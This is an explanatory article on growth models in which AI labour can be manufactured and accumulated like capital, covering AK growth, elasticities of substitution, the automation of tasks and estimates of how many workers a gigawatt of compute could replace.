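# Economic growth when AI labour can be manufactured: how capital becomes labour, what limits the process, and why the limiting input becomes expensive

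## What does it mean for AI to be both labour and capital?

Economists divide the inputs to production into labour, the work people do, and capital, the things people make to produce other things, such as machines, buildings, vehicles and software. Artificial intelligence (AI) has features of both. An AI system that can do a bookkeeper's job does the work of labour, but a company can build it, own it and order more of it, as it would a delivery van. If such systems could replace workers throughout the economy, companies could buy more labour and use the income it produced to buy still more. Economists who study this scenario ask how fast the economy would grow and which input would run short first.

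### The basic terms

A bakery's *output* is bread, and a country's output is everything it produces in a year. The bakery's ovens and mixers are its *capital*, and the hours its bakers work are its *labour*. A *production function* is the rule that gives the output for every combination of these inputs. Economists write it Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models relevant to AI, Trammell and Korinek (2020) assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output, as it would if the bakery's owner opened an identical second bakery with its own staff.

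The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with all other inputs held fixed. In a bakery with three ovens, for example, a third baker might add 60 loaves a day and a fourth only 10, because the fourth mostly waits for a free oven. In a competitive market each input earns its marginal product, because a firm that paid a baker less would lose that baker to a rival that paid more. The *labour share* is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. In rich countries it has long been roughly two thirds, and the rest goes to capital.

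The *elasticity of substitution* measures how readily one input replaces another. If the price of one input falls by 1 per cent relative to another, and buyers respond by using 2 per cent more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is two. For left and right shoes it is zero, because a person with ten left shoes and one right shoe has one pair, whatever left shoes cost. Economists call inputs gross substitutes when the elasticity is above one and gross complements when it is below one. Whether it is above or below one determines who gains from scarcity. The elasticity between food and other goods is below one. When food was much scarcer, as Trammell and Korinek point out, its owners could charge so much that people spent a larger part of their incomes on it. The elasticity between factory goods and handmade goods is above one, and people spent a larger share of their incomes on factory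 goods as these became plentiful.

The amount of capital changes over time through saving and depreciation. *Saving* is the part of output that people set aside for building capital instead of consuming, like the money a baker puts towards a new oven. *Depreciation* is the loss of capital through wear. If ovens last ten years, a bakery with ten of them has to buy about one a year to keep the same number, and its stock grows only if it saves enough to buy more.

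### Why capital could multiply and labour could not

A baker can use the money from selling bread to buy more ovens, but can only hire workers, not buy them. The number of people grows slowly, for reasons that have little to do with how profitable bread is.

The difference matters because ovens cannot easily replace bakers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), the later version of their survey, puts today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at one or below, which means the scarcer input limits output. An owner who keeps adding ovens without adding staff gets less from each, until all saving goes to replacing worn-out ovens. Accumulating machines therefore cannot sustain growth by itself. Rich countries have kept growing because technology has made each worker more effective, by about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

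Binder (2026) observes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, attributes this to the same shortage of workers, because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. The shortage is probably not the whole reason, since people also like to consume now rather than later, but it does explain why building many more factories would be a poor investment today.

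### What AI changes

Machines have replaced workers for centuries. A combine harvester does the work of many reapers, but it could not replace the farmer's judgement about when to cut. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, attribute this limit to know-how that people pick up from experience and cannot write down as rules. Much skilled work depends on such know-how, and each person can apply it only during their own working hours. Older software needed explicit rules, but AI systems learn from examples, and engineers can then apply what the systems have learned wherever there are computers to run them.

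*AI labour* here means work done by AI systems, with or without robot bodies, that could replace human work. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) include it in the production function as a third input, beside capital and human labour. They describe this artificial labour as like labour in production, because it takes over tasks from workers, and like capital in accumulation and ownership, because investors can build up a stock of it and collect the income it produces.

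### Copying an AI and running one

A trained AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which engineers adjust during training and which then determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the file containing these numbers can copy it for almost nothing, but the model does work only when a computer runs it, and every running copy occupies chips and uses electricity. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes AI as capital with a high fixed cost and cheap replication, which a firm can often deploy to millions of users at minimal extra cost. This description is accurate for copying the file but a poor guide to the cost of running it.

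An AI model can be free to download but expensive to run, as a case from July 2026 shows. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched a model, Kimi K3, and then stopped taking new subscribers. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, attributed the halt to surging demand and a shortage of computing capacity. About a week later, Moonshot put the whole model online for anyone to download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and fills 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, so downloading it over a fast home connection of one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours. Hyperstack, a firm that rents out computing hardware, relays Moonshot's advice to run the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. Few users could afford such equipment, as Leung (2026) noted in *Moonshot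 AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. Moonshot continued to charge customers $15 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output when it ran the model for them.

Smaller models need less hardware, but they still need some. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents an 816-billion-parameter model that runs on two Apple Mac Studio computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. The memory has to hold the entire model, and for every token the chips must read the part of it that the token requires. Adding a second pair of machines would increase the work the model can do, but saving a second copy of the file on the first pair would not.

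Any number of users can share the knowledge in a model at once, but a chip processing one firm's accounts can't process another's at the same time. The quantity of AI labour therefore depends on *compute*, the capacity to run calculations. Chips in powered data centres supply this capacity. Ide and Talamàs likewise model AI as a technology that converts compute into agents.

Physical work also requires a body. Binder argues that a humanoid robot uses much the same parts as a car and should cost tens of thousands of dollars if factories made it in similar numbers. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would recover its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and idle time, and assumes that the robot can do the job. The robot would still be a good purchase if the payback period were several times longer.

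### Train once, deploy many

A hospital that wants a hundred more surgeons must wait for a hundred people to each spend years learning surgery, whereas an AI company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its hardware allows. Epoch AI, an AI research group, calls this "train once, deploy many". Companies commonly use tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI chip) to train a leading model, but only a few dozen to run one copy. Because every copy benefits from the training, companies can afford to spend far more on training one model than anyone would spend on educating one person.

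Epoch AI also concludes that AI labour has increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the compute more than doubles the output. Its argument depends on two quantities, the compute used to train a model (T) and the compute used to run it, called *inference* (I). Running twice as many copies doubles output, so output is proportional to I. Developers can also use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for running, because a better-trained model reaches the same result with less calculation. Epoch AI supposes that raising T by a factor of x lets developers cut I by a factor of x<sup>c</sup>, where c is a constant. Output is therefore proportional to I × T<sup>c</sup>. Epoch AI puts c at around one, with much uncertainty. If c is exactly one, a company that doubled both T and I would get four times the output, because having more copies would double it and having better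 ones would double it again.

Human economies have only one of these two sources of increasing returns. Twice as many people with twice the equipment make twice the goods, and some of them also find new ideas that raise everyone's productivity. But people cannot quickly pass a finished education to a newcomer. The fourfold figure for AI depends on a trade between training and running that holds over only a few orders of magnitude. The trade must eventually fail, because every task takes some minimum amount of calculation, however well trained the model is. The formula also counts output at fixed prices, whereas a large increase in the supply of any one service would lower its price.

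### What the scenario assumes

The first assumption is *full automation*, which means that machines can do every task that production needs. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, states it as the assumption that compute can feasibly perform all economically valuable work. Binder extends it to physical work by arguing that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control needed to operate a robot. People have steered mechanical arms through skilled work on radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that the hardware is capable but not that software can replace the person at the controls. In August 2026 Binder thought AI systems were still far from general human ability, and reported having tried and failed to automate Binder's own job. Some tasks may also stay human because customers want a person. The machines need not be cheap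 at the start. Trammell and Korinek show that if they can be built at any finite cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building.

The machines' output must also be able to buy more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, say that labour then becomes "accumulable". In their model, saving adds AI workers to the stock and depreciation removes them, as with ovens. A necessary input that money could not expand, such as land, would weaken this condition, and a lack of finance might too. Workers' savings fund part of today's investment, and automation can reduce the wages those savings come from. Edhan and Hellman therefore distinguish machines that are technically able to reproduce from an automated sector whose own income pays for its continued expansion. They use the term "automation breakaway" for the point at which saving from capital and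 AI labour covers the full cost of that expansion.

Lastly, the process depends on governments not forbidding it. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation seriously as an obstacle but think that stopping the process would generally require lasting global coordination. Binder likewise expects any state or country that banned the robots to lose investment and income to its neighbours. Both arguments are about incentives, and neither shows that governments would fail if they tried to stop the process.

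None of the three assumptions includes a date. Binder remarks that nobody knows whether AI of the necessary kind will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but an economist can work out its consequences without knowing when, or whether, it will arrive.

### The loop and its doubling time

If all three hold, firms put part of their output into chips, power stations and robots, which supply more AI labour. That labour produces more output, including more of the same equipment. Together, the machines are *self-replicating capital*, meaning they can produce more machines like themselves without human labour. New ovens no longer stand idle, because bakers can be manufactured too. *The AI industrial explosion* describes the limit on growth as the speed at which physical capital can reproduce itself. In the simplest models, output then grows by a constant proportion each year.

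Such rates are easier to picture as a *doubling time*. A quantity that grows at a steady continuous rate g multiplies by e<sup>gt</sup> in t years, so it doubles when t = ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. For growth of r per year, the continuous rate is ln(1 + r). An economy therefore doubles in 35 years at 2 per cent annual growth, and in a little over two and a half years at 30 per cent, the threshold Erdil and Besiroglu use for "explosive" growth.

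Compute has recently grown faster than either. *Measuring the AI Economy*, a 2026 Bank of Canada paper, estimates that raw AI computing capacity in the United States grew by more than 200 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, which means it more than tripled each year and doubled in under eight months. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares the growth of chips with that of people, whose numbers nobody can double in a year. A human workforce growing by 1 per cent a year would take about 70 years to double.

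## Why does growth speed up when capital can become labour?

Growth speeds up only if each extra machine still adds enough output when there are already many machines. Doubling the number of chips does not by itself double an economy's output.

### Why more machines are not enough today

Suppose an economy has a fixed workforce and the production function Y = K<sup>1/3</sup>L<sup>2/3</sup>. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is then one, the top of the range that Trammell and Korinek give for today's economy. The economy starts with capital worth two years of output, saves 20 per cent of its output and loses 5 per cent of its capital to wear each year. At first, saving adds 10 per cent a year to the capital stock and wear removes 5 per cent, so the stock grows by 5 per cent a year.

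Output grows only a third as fast as capital, so each dollar of capital yields less output as the stock grows. A dollar yields 50 cents a year at the start, but only 25 cents once the stock has reached 2.8 times its initial size. People save a fifth of that, which is just enough to replace the 5 per cent of capital that wears out each year, so growth stops with output 41 per cent above its starting level. If people doubled their saving rate, growth would resume, but it would stop again once output had reached twice its initial level.

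In the Solow model, the standard starting point for growth theory, lasting growth in output per person has to come from technology. Trammell and Korinek explain why inventors have concentrated on technology that makes workers more effective. Capital accumulates as output rises but labour does not, so an invention that makes scarce workers more productive usually earns more than one that does the same for plentiful machines.

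### When machines can do everything workers do

The simplest model of full automation in the September 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's survey is

Y = AK + BL.

Here B is the output of one worker and A is the yearly output of one unit of capital. Total output is the sum of what machines and people produce, so a new machine adds A whether there are ten others or ten billion. When the output consists of machines, A is also the number of machines one machine can build in a year.

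If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction d of capital wears out each year, the capital stock grows by sY − dK. Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

growth of capital = sA − d + sBL/K.

The last term is the part of investment that comes from human workers' output. It shrinks as K grows, so the growth rate approaches sA − d, provided sA is larger than d. Economists call this *AK growth*, after the part of the production function that dominates as K grows. Growth continues without technological progress because the returns to saving don't diminish.

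Suppose an AI unit costs $100,000, produces $60,000 of output a year after running costs, and loses 20 per cent of its value annually. Then A is 0.6 and d is 0.2. An economy with 100 such units produces $6 million a year. If it saves half, it has $3 million to invest, of which $2 million offsets wear and $1 million buys ten more units. The stock grows at 10 per cent a year and, with continuous reinvestment, doubles in about seven years. If the economy saves 80 per cent, the stock grows at 28 per cent and doubles in about two and a half years. Offsetting wear still costs $2 million, so a much larger share of the investment goes to expansion.

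The process can also stall if people save too little. At a saving rate of one third, these units only pay for their own replacement. At 20 per cent, close to what people save now, each unit produces $12,000 of investment but loses $20,000 to wear, so the stock levels off at the size that this investment and workers' savings can together maintain. Full automation therefore produces fast growth only if the machines are productive enough, or people save enough, for sA to exceed d by a wide margin.

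### Would people save that much?

A higher return rewards saving, but it also makes people richer later, so they have a reason to consume more now. Trammell and Korinek therefore leave open whether the saving rate would rise or fall. They point out that people who live mainly on capital income currently save more than people who live on wages, so automation could raise saving by moving income from wage earners to capital owners. Edhan and Hellman find that this shift can be strong enough to finance further automation even when that automation lowers total output.

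*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) derives saving from how much people value consumption now over consumption later. In its model, growth after full automation equals A, minus depreciation, minus the rate at which people discount the future, all divided by a number that measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. With the paper's values, this is (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) / 2, or 18 per cent a year. The model implies that people would then save 56 per cent of output, compared with about 20 per cent today, because capital would return 40 per cent a year after depreciation. The growth rate depends heavily on A, which can't be measured directly in an economy without full automation. If A were 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth would be 8 per cent.

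In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, AI workers and ordinary equipment complement each other, but because saving can expand both, doubling investment in each still doubles output. Using figures for the American economy, they calculate that growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if one AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s<sup>10/7</sup>, where s is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20 per cent the limit is about $15,000, and at 40 per cent about $40,000. They estimate that an AI worker would cost $15,000, assuming software as efficient as the human brain.

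Erdil and Besiroglu assume that depreciation is far below 30 per cent. If AI workers and equipment both lost 20 per cent of their value each year, the same growth would require a saving rate of about a third under their equations. They find that delays matter less, with growth only slightly lower when investment takes a few years to produce working machines.

### What happens when the machines improve

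So far A has been constant, but it rises if each unit produces more or if a unit with the same output becomes cheaper to build. If A starts at 0.6 and grows by 10 per cent a year in the example with a saving rate of 50 per cent, the capital stock grows at an annual rate of 10 per cent at first, 28 per cent after five years and 58 per cent after ten. Output grows even faster, because each unit of capital is also producing more. Growth whose rate keeps rising is called *superexponential*.

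Trammell and Korinek expect research to turn towards raising A once workers no longer hold back output, since machines would then be the larger input. They also show that, under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving could not fall fast enough to cancel the acceleration. However, industrial data on how quickly factories can reproduce their own equipment put an upper bound on A, at least for a time.

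### Hanson's estimate from 2001

Hanson made an early calculation of this kind in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), which adds two uses of computers to a Solow model. Ordinary computers complement workers, while computers running machine intelligence replace them. At first machine intelligence is too expensive to build, but as computer prices fall, it becomes as profitable as ordinary computing. Investors then build as much of it as the demand for labour justifies.

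Hanson gave labour a weight of 0.25 in production, computers 0.02, and all other capital, including education, 0.5. Population grew by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improved by 1 per cent and computer prices halved every two years, which is a continuous decline of about 35 per cent a year. Before machine intelligence, growth in the model is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%,

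and the economy doubles every 16 years. Machine intelligence moves labour's weight of 0.25 over to computers, so that growth becomes

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%,

and the economy doubles every 18 months.

Almost all of that 45 per cent comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling, the second formula would give about 4.3 per cent, the same rate as before machine intelligence. Hanson's weights sum to only 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output, and accumulation alone runs into diminishing returns, as in the Solow model. The mechanism therefore differs from AK growth with a constant A, because labour becomes something whose price falls as fast as the price of computers.

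Hanson called the estimate conservative because the model has these diminishing returns, whereas growth theorists often assume constant or increasing returns, and because faster growth in the model does not speed up technological progress. But the model also assumes that capital never wears out and that new capital is ready for use immediately, which makes the estimate less conservative.

Hanson also tested a version in which people continue to want certain services from humans, so human labour keeps a weight of 0.05. The doubling time is then 27 months instead of 18. Another version, in which technology improves with production experience, is far more sensitive to the weights. Moving less than a twentieth of labour's weight to computers cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving slightly more leaves the model with no steady growth rate. Because this result changes so much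 with the third decimal place of an input, it is weak evidence about a real economy. Hanson also cited a projection from historical trends that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025, which has not happened.

### Why even expensive robots would eventually pay

In Hanson's model machines replace workers because computers get cheaper. Trammell and Korinek also work out when rising wages would bring about the same switch, even if the cost of machines stayed the same. They suppose that capital can take two forms, equipment that workers use and robots that replace workers:

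Y = A(zK)<sup>α</sup>(L + θ(1 − z)K)<sup>1−α</sup>.

A share z of capital is equipment, and the rest is robots. Robot productivity, θ, is the number of workers that one unit of capital can replace, so replacing one worker takes 1/θ units of capital. The exponent α is the weight of equipment in production, and A here is the general level of technology.

At first all capital is equipment. Another unit of it adds αY/K to output, while a unit spent on robots would add θ(1 − α)Y/L. Robots become the better purchase when the second amount exceeds the first, which happens when

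K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α).

The left side is equipment per worker, which rises along with wages as the economy grows, so it eventually exceeds any fixed number on the right. From then on, investors divide new capital between equipment and robots in constant proportions, and output becomes a linear function of K, as in the AK model.

Erdil and Besiroglu put American capital at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. With α at one third, a robot that could replace an average worker in every task would already be worth building at any price below roughly $850,000. This figure is rough, because the $70 trillion includes capital that has little to do with equipping workers and the model leaves out the robot's electricity, but it suggests that robots' limited abilities are a bigger obstacle today than their cost. A $10 million robot would not be worth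 building until capital per worker had grown almost twelvefold, which would take a little over 120 years at 2 per cent a year.

The argument depends on machines being able to do all the work at some price, which rising wages cannot guarantee. It also depends on robots remaining affordable as wages rise. This second condition is plausible if robots do most of the work of building robots, because higher wages then add little to their price.

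### The race between automation and capital

Automation happens gradually, and Korinek and Suh model it task by task. They divide work into small tasks that all contribute to output and cannot easily replace one another. People can do every task, and machines can do a growing share of them. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker.

Suppose machines can do 80 per cent of tasks and there are ten units of capital per worker. Each task done by machines then has more machines than each remaining task has people, so labour limits output. If there are only three units of capital per worker, there are too few machines to staff 80 per cent of the tasks as fully as people staff the rest, so some people work on tasks that machines could also do. An extra machine there adds as much output as an extra person, and output becomes Y = A(K + L), which is AK growth again. The dividing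 line is four units of capital per worker, because 80 divided by 20 is four. In general, labour stays scarce as long as K/L exceeds the share of tasks that machines can do divided by the share that only people can do.

Automating a task gives existing machines more to do and moves the economy towards AK growth. Saving has the opposite effect, because it adds machines and so makes people scarce again in the tasks that still need them.

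In the simulation that resembles the past, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, capital easily keeps up with automation, and output grows by about 2 per cent a year. In two others, machines can do every task within 20 years in one and within 5 in the other, and growth settles at 18 per cent in both. In a fourth, a burst of automation leaves some tasks that are hard to automate. The economy enters the AK regime and accumulates capital quickly, but around the ninth year it has so much capital that labour limits output again. Fast growth can therefore begin before machines can do every task, and then end because the remaining tasks still need people.

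Rapid automation can also produce high growth for a few years without AK growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, examines the period to 2030, assuming that capital adjusts slowly and robotics does not advance rapidly. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15 per cent a year. That growth comes from moving many tasks to AI in a short time, whereas AK growth would continue after the last task had moved. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The paper gives no probabilities for either scenario.

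### If machines replace workers only partly

Perfect substitution is a stronger assumption than fast growth requires. A more general production function lets the elasticity of substitution, ε, take any value:

Y = [a(AK)<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a)(BL)<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε.

The number a sets the weight of capital. When ε is above one, machines and people are gross substitutes and ρ is positive. As capital becomes abundant, output per unit of capital then falls towards a<sup>1/ρ</sup>A without going below it, and growth continues if the saving from that minimum output exceeds depreciation. When ε is one or less, output per unit of capital falls towards zero.

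In the following figures, a is 0.5 and A is 1.2, so under perfect substitution each $100,000 of capital produces $60,000 of output, as the AI unit does. Depreciation is again 20 per cent, and human productivity does not improve.

| Elasticity of substitution | Long-run yearly output per dollar of capital | Lasting growth, saving 50% | Lasting growth, saving 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 60 cents | 10% | 28% |
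| 5 | 50 cents | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 30 cents | none | 4% |
| 1 or below | falls towards zero | none | none |

Growth is still rapid when the elasticity of substitution is five. At two, the inputs are still gross substitutes, but growth is slow even if the saving rate is very high, and there is no growth if it is only high. An estimate that the elasticity had risen just above one would therefore be weak evidence that explosive growth was coming.

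### If only the making of machines is automated

Factories might be able to build robots, chips and power stations without people long before restaurants and nurseries can operate without staff. Trammell and Korinek consider this case separately. Capital still grows at sA − d, but s is now the share of capital used to make more capital. The consumption sector uses the remaining capital together with human labour.

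Consumers' gains depend on how that second sector combines capital and labour. If its output is proportional to K<sup>α</sup>L<sup>1−α</sup>, consumption grows at α times the rate of capital. With α at one third, 28 per cent growth in capital gives a little over 9 per cent growth in consumption, still several times today's rate. If capital and labour are gross complements, extra capital eventually stops helping, as when a restaurant has all the ovens its cooks can use, and consumption grows only as fast as workers become more effective. Measured total output could still grow rapidly, because it includes the new machines. Trammell and Korinek set this two-sector case aside for most of their analysis because, without broad substitution of capital for labour, consumption can keep growing fast only if the elasticity of substitution is exactly one.

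If machines could reproduce without people, the share of spending on them that goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier down the chain, would approach 100%. A rise in this share could therefore be an early sign of such a change. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* measures the share for particular industries. Trammell and Korinek reported in 2025 that they had found little sign of the change in the supply chains of robots and computer equipment.

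### Data as a second stock that accumulates

In these models, the list of tasks that machines can do grows for reasons outside the model. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) makes this growth depend on production. Performing a task generates data that make machines better at it, and firms automate the task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. Data have diminishing returns, so each additional record of a surgical operation improves a machine's performance less than the one before, but unlike machines, data in the model do not wear out.

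If the amount of capital is fixed, this process is slow. The share of tasks left to people declines as a power law, so if it halved between the first year and the tenth, it would not halve again until about the hundredth. Capital accumulation by itself also gives only finite growth. When data and capital both accumulate, output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time, because more output generates more data, which makes capital more productive and leads to more investment and output. This result holds even when tasks are gross complements, because the range of automated tasks keeps expanding until machines can replace people throughout production.

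Farboodi and colleagues explain the mechanism with the equation Y = AK, in which A now rises with output, as Y<sup>ω</sup> for some positive ω, instead of staying constant. Growth can accelerate slowly. If ω is 0.1, a tenfold rise in output raises A by about a quarter. In an economy with the earlier 50 per cent saving rate, capital growth would rise from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent after a tenfold rise in output, and to about 28 per cent after a hundredfold rise.

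No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so some assumption in the model must fail before output becomes infinite. The most doubtful assumption is that data can raise the productivity of machines without limit. A robot with perfect knowledge of bricklaying still needs time to lift each brick. If A stopped rising at some level, growth would settle at the AK rate for that level.

### The assumption that carries the conclusion

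Except in Hanson's version, where falling computer prices cause most of the speed-up, fast growth in these models requires an extra unit of capital to produce well above d/s even when capital is already very abundant. Here d/s is the output per unit of capital at which saving only replaces what wears out. Output can stay above that level only if money can buy more of everything that production needs, including the work that people now do. In *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, Ray and Mookherjee (2021) formalise this requirement as a "self-replication condition" on the production of robot services. They also require a minimum of patience, which in practice means enough saving.

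Economists have looked for signs that this substitution has begun. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) identified the key question as how easily information and conventional inputs can substitute for each other, and concluded from several tests that a singularity was not near. Trammell and Korinek report that the conclusion still holds when the analysis is extended to 2025, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation as of July 2026. These findings are good evidence that AK growth has not started, but weaker evidence about the future, because the data come from an economy whose machines could not yet do most of the remaining human tasks.

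The main theoretical objection is that those remaining tasks limit output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain with many weak links. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting, so faster inversion adds little. In Korinek and Suh's starting economy, machines do 61 per cent of tasks, yet unlimited capital would raise output by only about half. Jones concludes that growth will not accelerate until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

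Trammell and Korinek reply to a related objection, that people will always move on to new tasks. They argue that human abilities are finite, so machines that matched all of them could do any new task too. That seems right, but it doesn't show how long machines will take to match the last of those abilities, and Jones's argument is about that delay.

Even with weak links, growth can speed up before machines take over the last task. In Korinek and Suh's model with an endless tail of human tasks, growth is twice the rate at which machines take over the remaining tasks, until it reaches the ceiling of 18 per cent set by saving. If machines take over 5 per cent of those tasks a year, for example, growth is 10 per cent. Jones and Tonetti (2026) find in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that, in the American sectors they studied, the productivity of capital at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage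 points a year faster than that of labour. Productivity at a task therefore starts to grow faster once machines take it over, which is another reason to expect some acceleration before every task is automated.

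## How much labour does a unit of compute supply?

The labour that a new data centre adds to an economy depends on how many people's work its chips can do. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a hundred million AI systems as productive as a typical American worker would come close to doubling the American workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. If the available hardware could run only a small number, the economy would hardly change.

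Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents or in gigawatts. An H100-equivalent is the compute of one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that performs about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. A gigawatt is the power supply of a very large data centre. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which it runs for the AI company Anthropic, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and uses 1.1 gigawatts, or 640,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, according to Epoch AI. The world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 was 15 million H100-equivalents on a little over 10 gigawatts, or nearly 1.5 million per gigawatt, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. One million per gigawatt is a convenient round figure between these two. At that rate, one worker per H100-equivalent equals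 a million workers per gigawatt.

### Comparing chips with brains

One way to estimate the number of workers is to divide the speed of the chips by the speed of a human brain. Carlsmith (2020) estimated that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, each second, and allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each signal. This gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, and Carlsmith's central figure is 10<sup>15</sup>.

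Trammell and Korinek apply the central figure, 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per brain, to the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 and estimate that they could supply about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so the estimate amounts to one researcher per H100-equivalent. The chips' combined computing capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years.

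A 2026 input-output model of the American economy uses the same figure for the brain, 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but gets far more workers. In the model, a server with eight GPUs performs about 30 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it could run 30 brains at once. The server runs all year, whereas a person works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. Replacing one worker therefore takes an average of only 0.23 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second (2,000/8,760 of a brain), and the server replaces about 130 workers. The server costs $275,000. Its share of the building, cooling, power equipment and networking brings the total to $425,000, or about $3,300 per worker.

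Such a server draws about 12 kilowatts, so a gigawatt runs 83,000 of them and supplies the labour of 11 million workers. That is about nine workers per H100-equivalent, compared with one for Trammell and Korinek's chips. The difference in hours accounts for a factor of 4.4 and the use of 8-bit numbers for a factor of two, which together explain the difference.

Uncertainty about how much computation it takes to match a brain has a much larger effect. If it took 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, the server would replace 1.3 workers, at a cost of more than $300,000 each. If it took 10<sup>13</sup>, the server would replace 13,000. The calculation also assumes that the chips run at full speed. Epoch AI assumes that chips serving users achieve 5 to 30 per cent of their maximum speed. At those rates, the server would replace between 7 and 39 workers if matching a brain took 10<sup>15</sup>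 operations a second. Nobody has yet written software that does everything a brain does as efficiently as the brain, although programs for particular tasks can be far more efficient.

### Counting tokens

A second group of estimates starts from the text that AI models produce. In October 2025, Epoch AI asked how many people's work OpenAI could do with GPT-5, counting only tasks the model could perform. OpenAI then had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. GPT-5 uses somewhere between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, which suggests 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied an estimated 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens and added a quarter for business customers, which gives 20 trillion. Its final median estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

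Converting tokens into a number of workers is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens equal a day's thinking by 80 million people. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also used tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a programming task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's chips could do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated a median of 7 million workers, about 15 per H100-equivalent, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

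*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from March 2026, instead assumes that every AI worker uses a steady 100 tokens a second. A server with eight GPUs can produce about 3,000 tokens a second, and the post assumes that half of this capacity is reserved for busy periods. The other half supports 15 workers per server, or about two per GPU, which gives 6.8 million workers on the 3.6 million GPUs that the post assigns to running models worldwide. The post also estimates that 10 gigawatts of electricity would support 15.4 million workers, or 1.5 million per gigawatt, at 650 watts per worker including cooling.

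Dwarkesh Patel gave a similar figure, roughly a million white-collar workers per gigawatt, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He made this guess in conversation to work out what a gigawatt might earn. It implies one kilowatt per worker, about what an H100 draws together with its share of the cooling and other equipment.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents future chips could run. An *agent* here is one continuously running session of a model that can use tools and work through a task in many steps. Chip production currently depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, so Li and Bye used projected memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many Nvidia GB300 chips manufacturers could build. Running the most capable models day and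 night, these chips would match the weekly hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, they would support 1.9 billion agents at once and match the hours of 8 billion employees.

### The estimates on one scale

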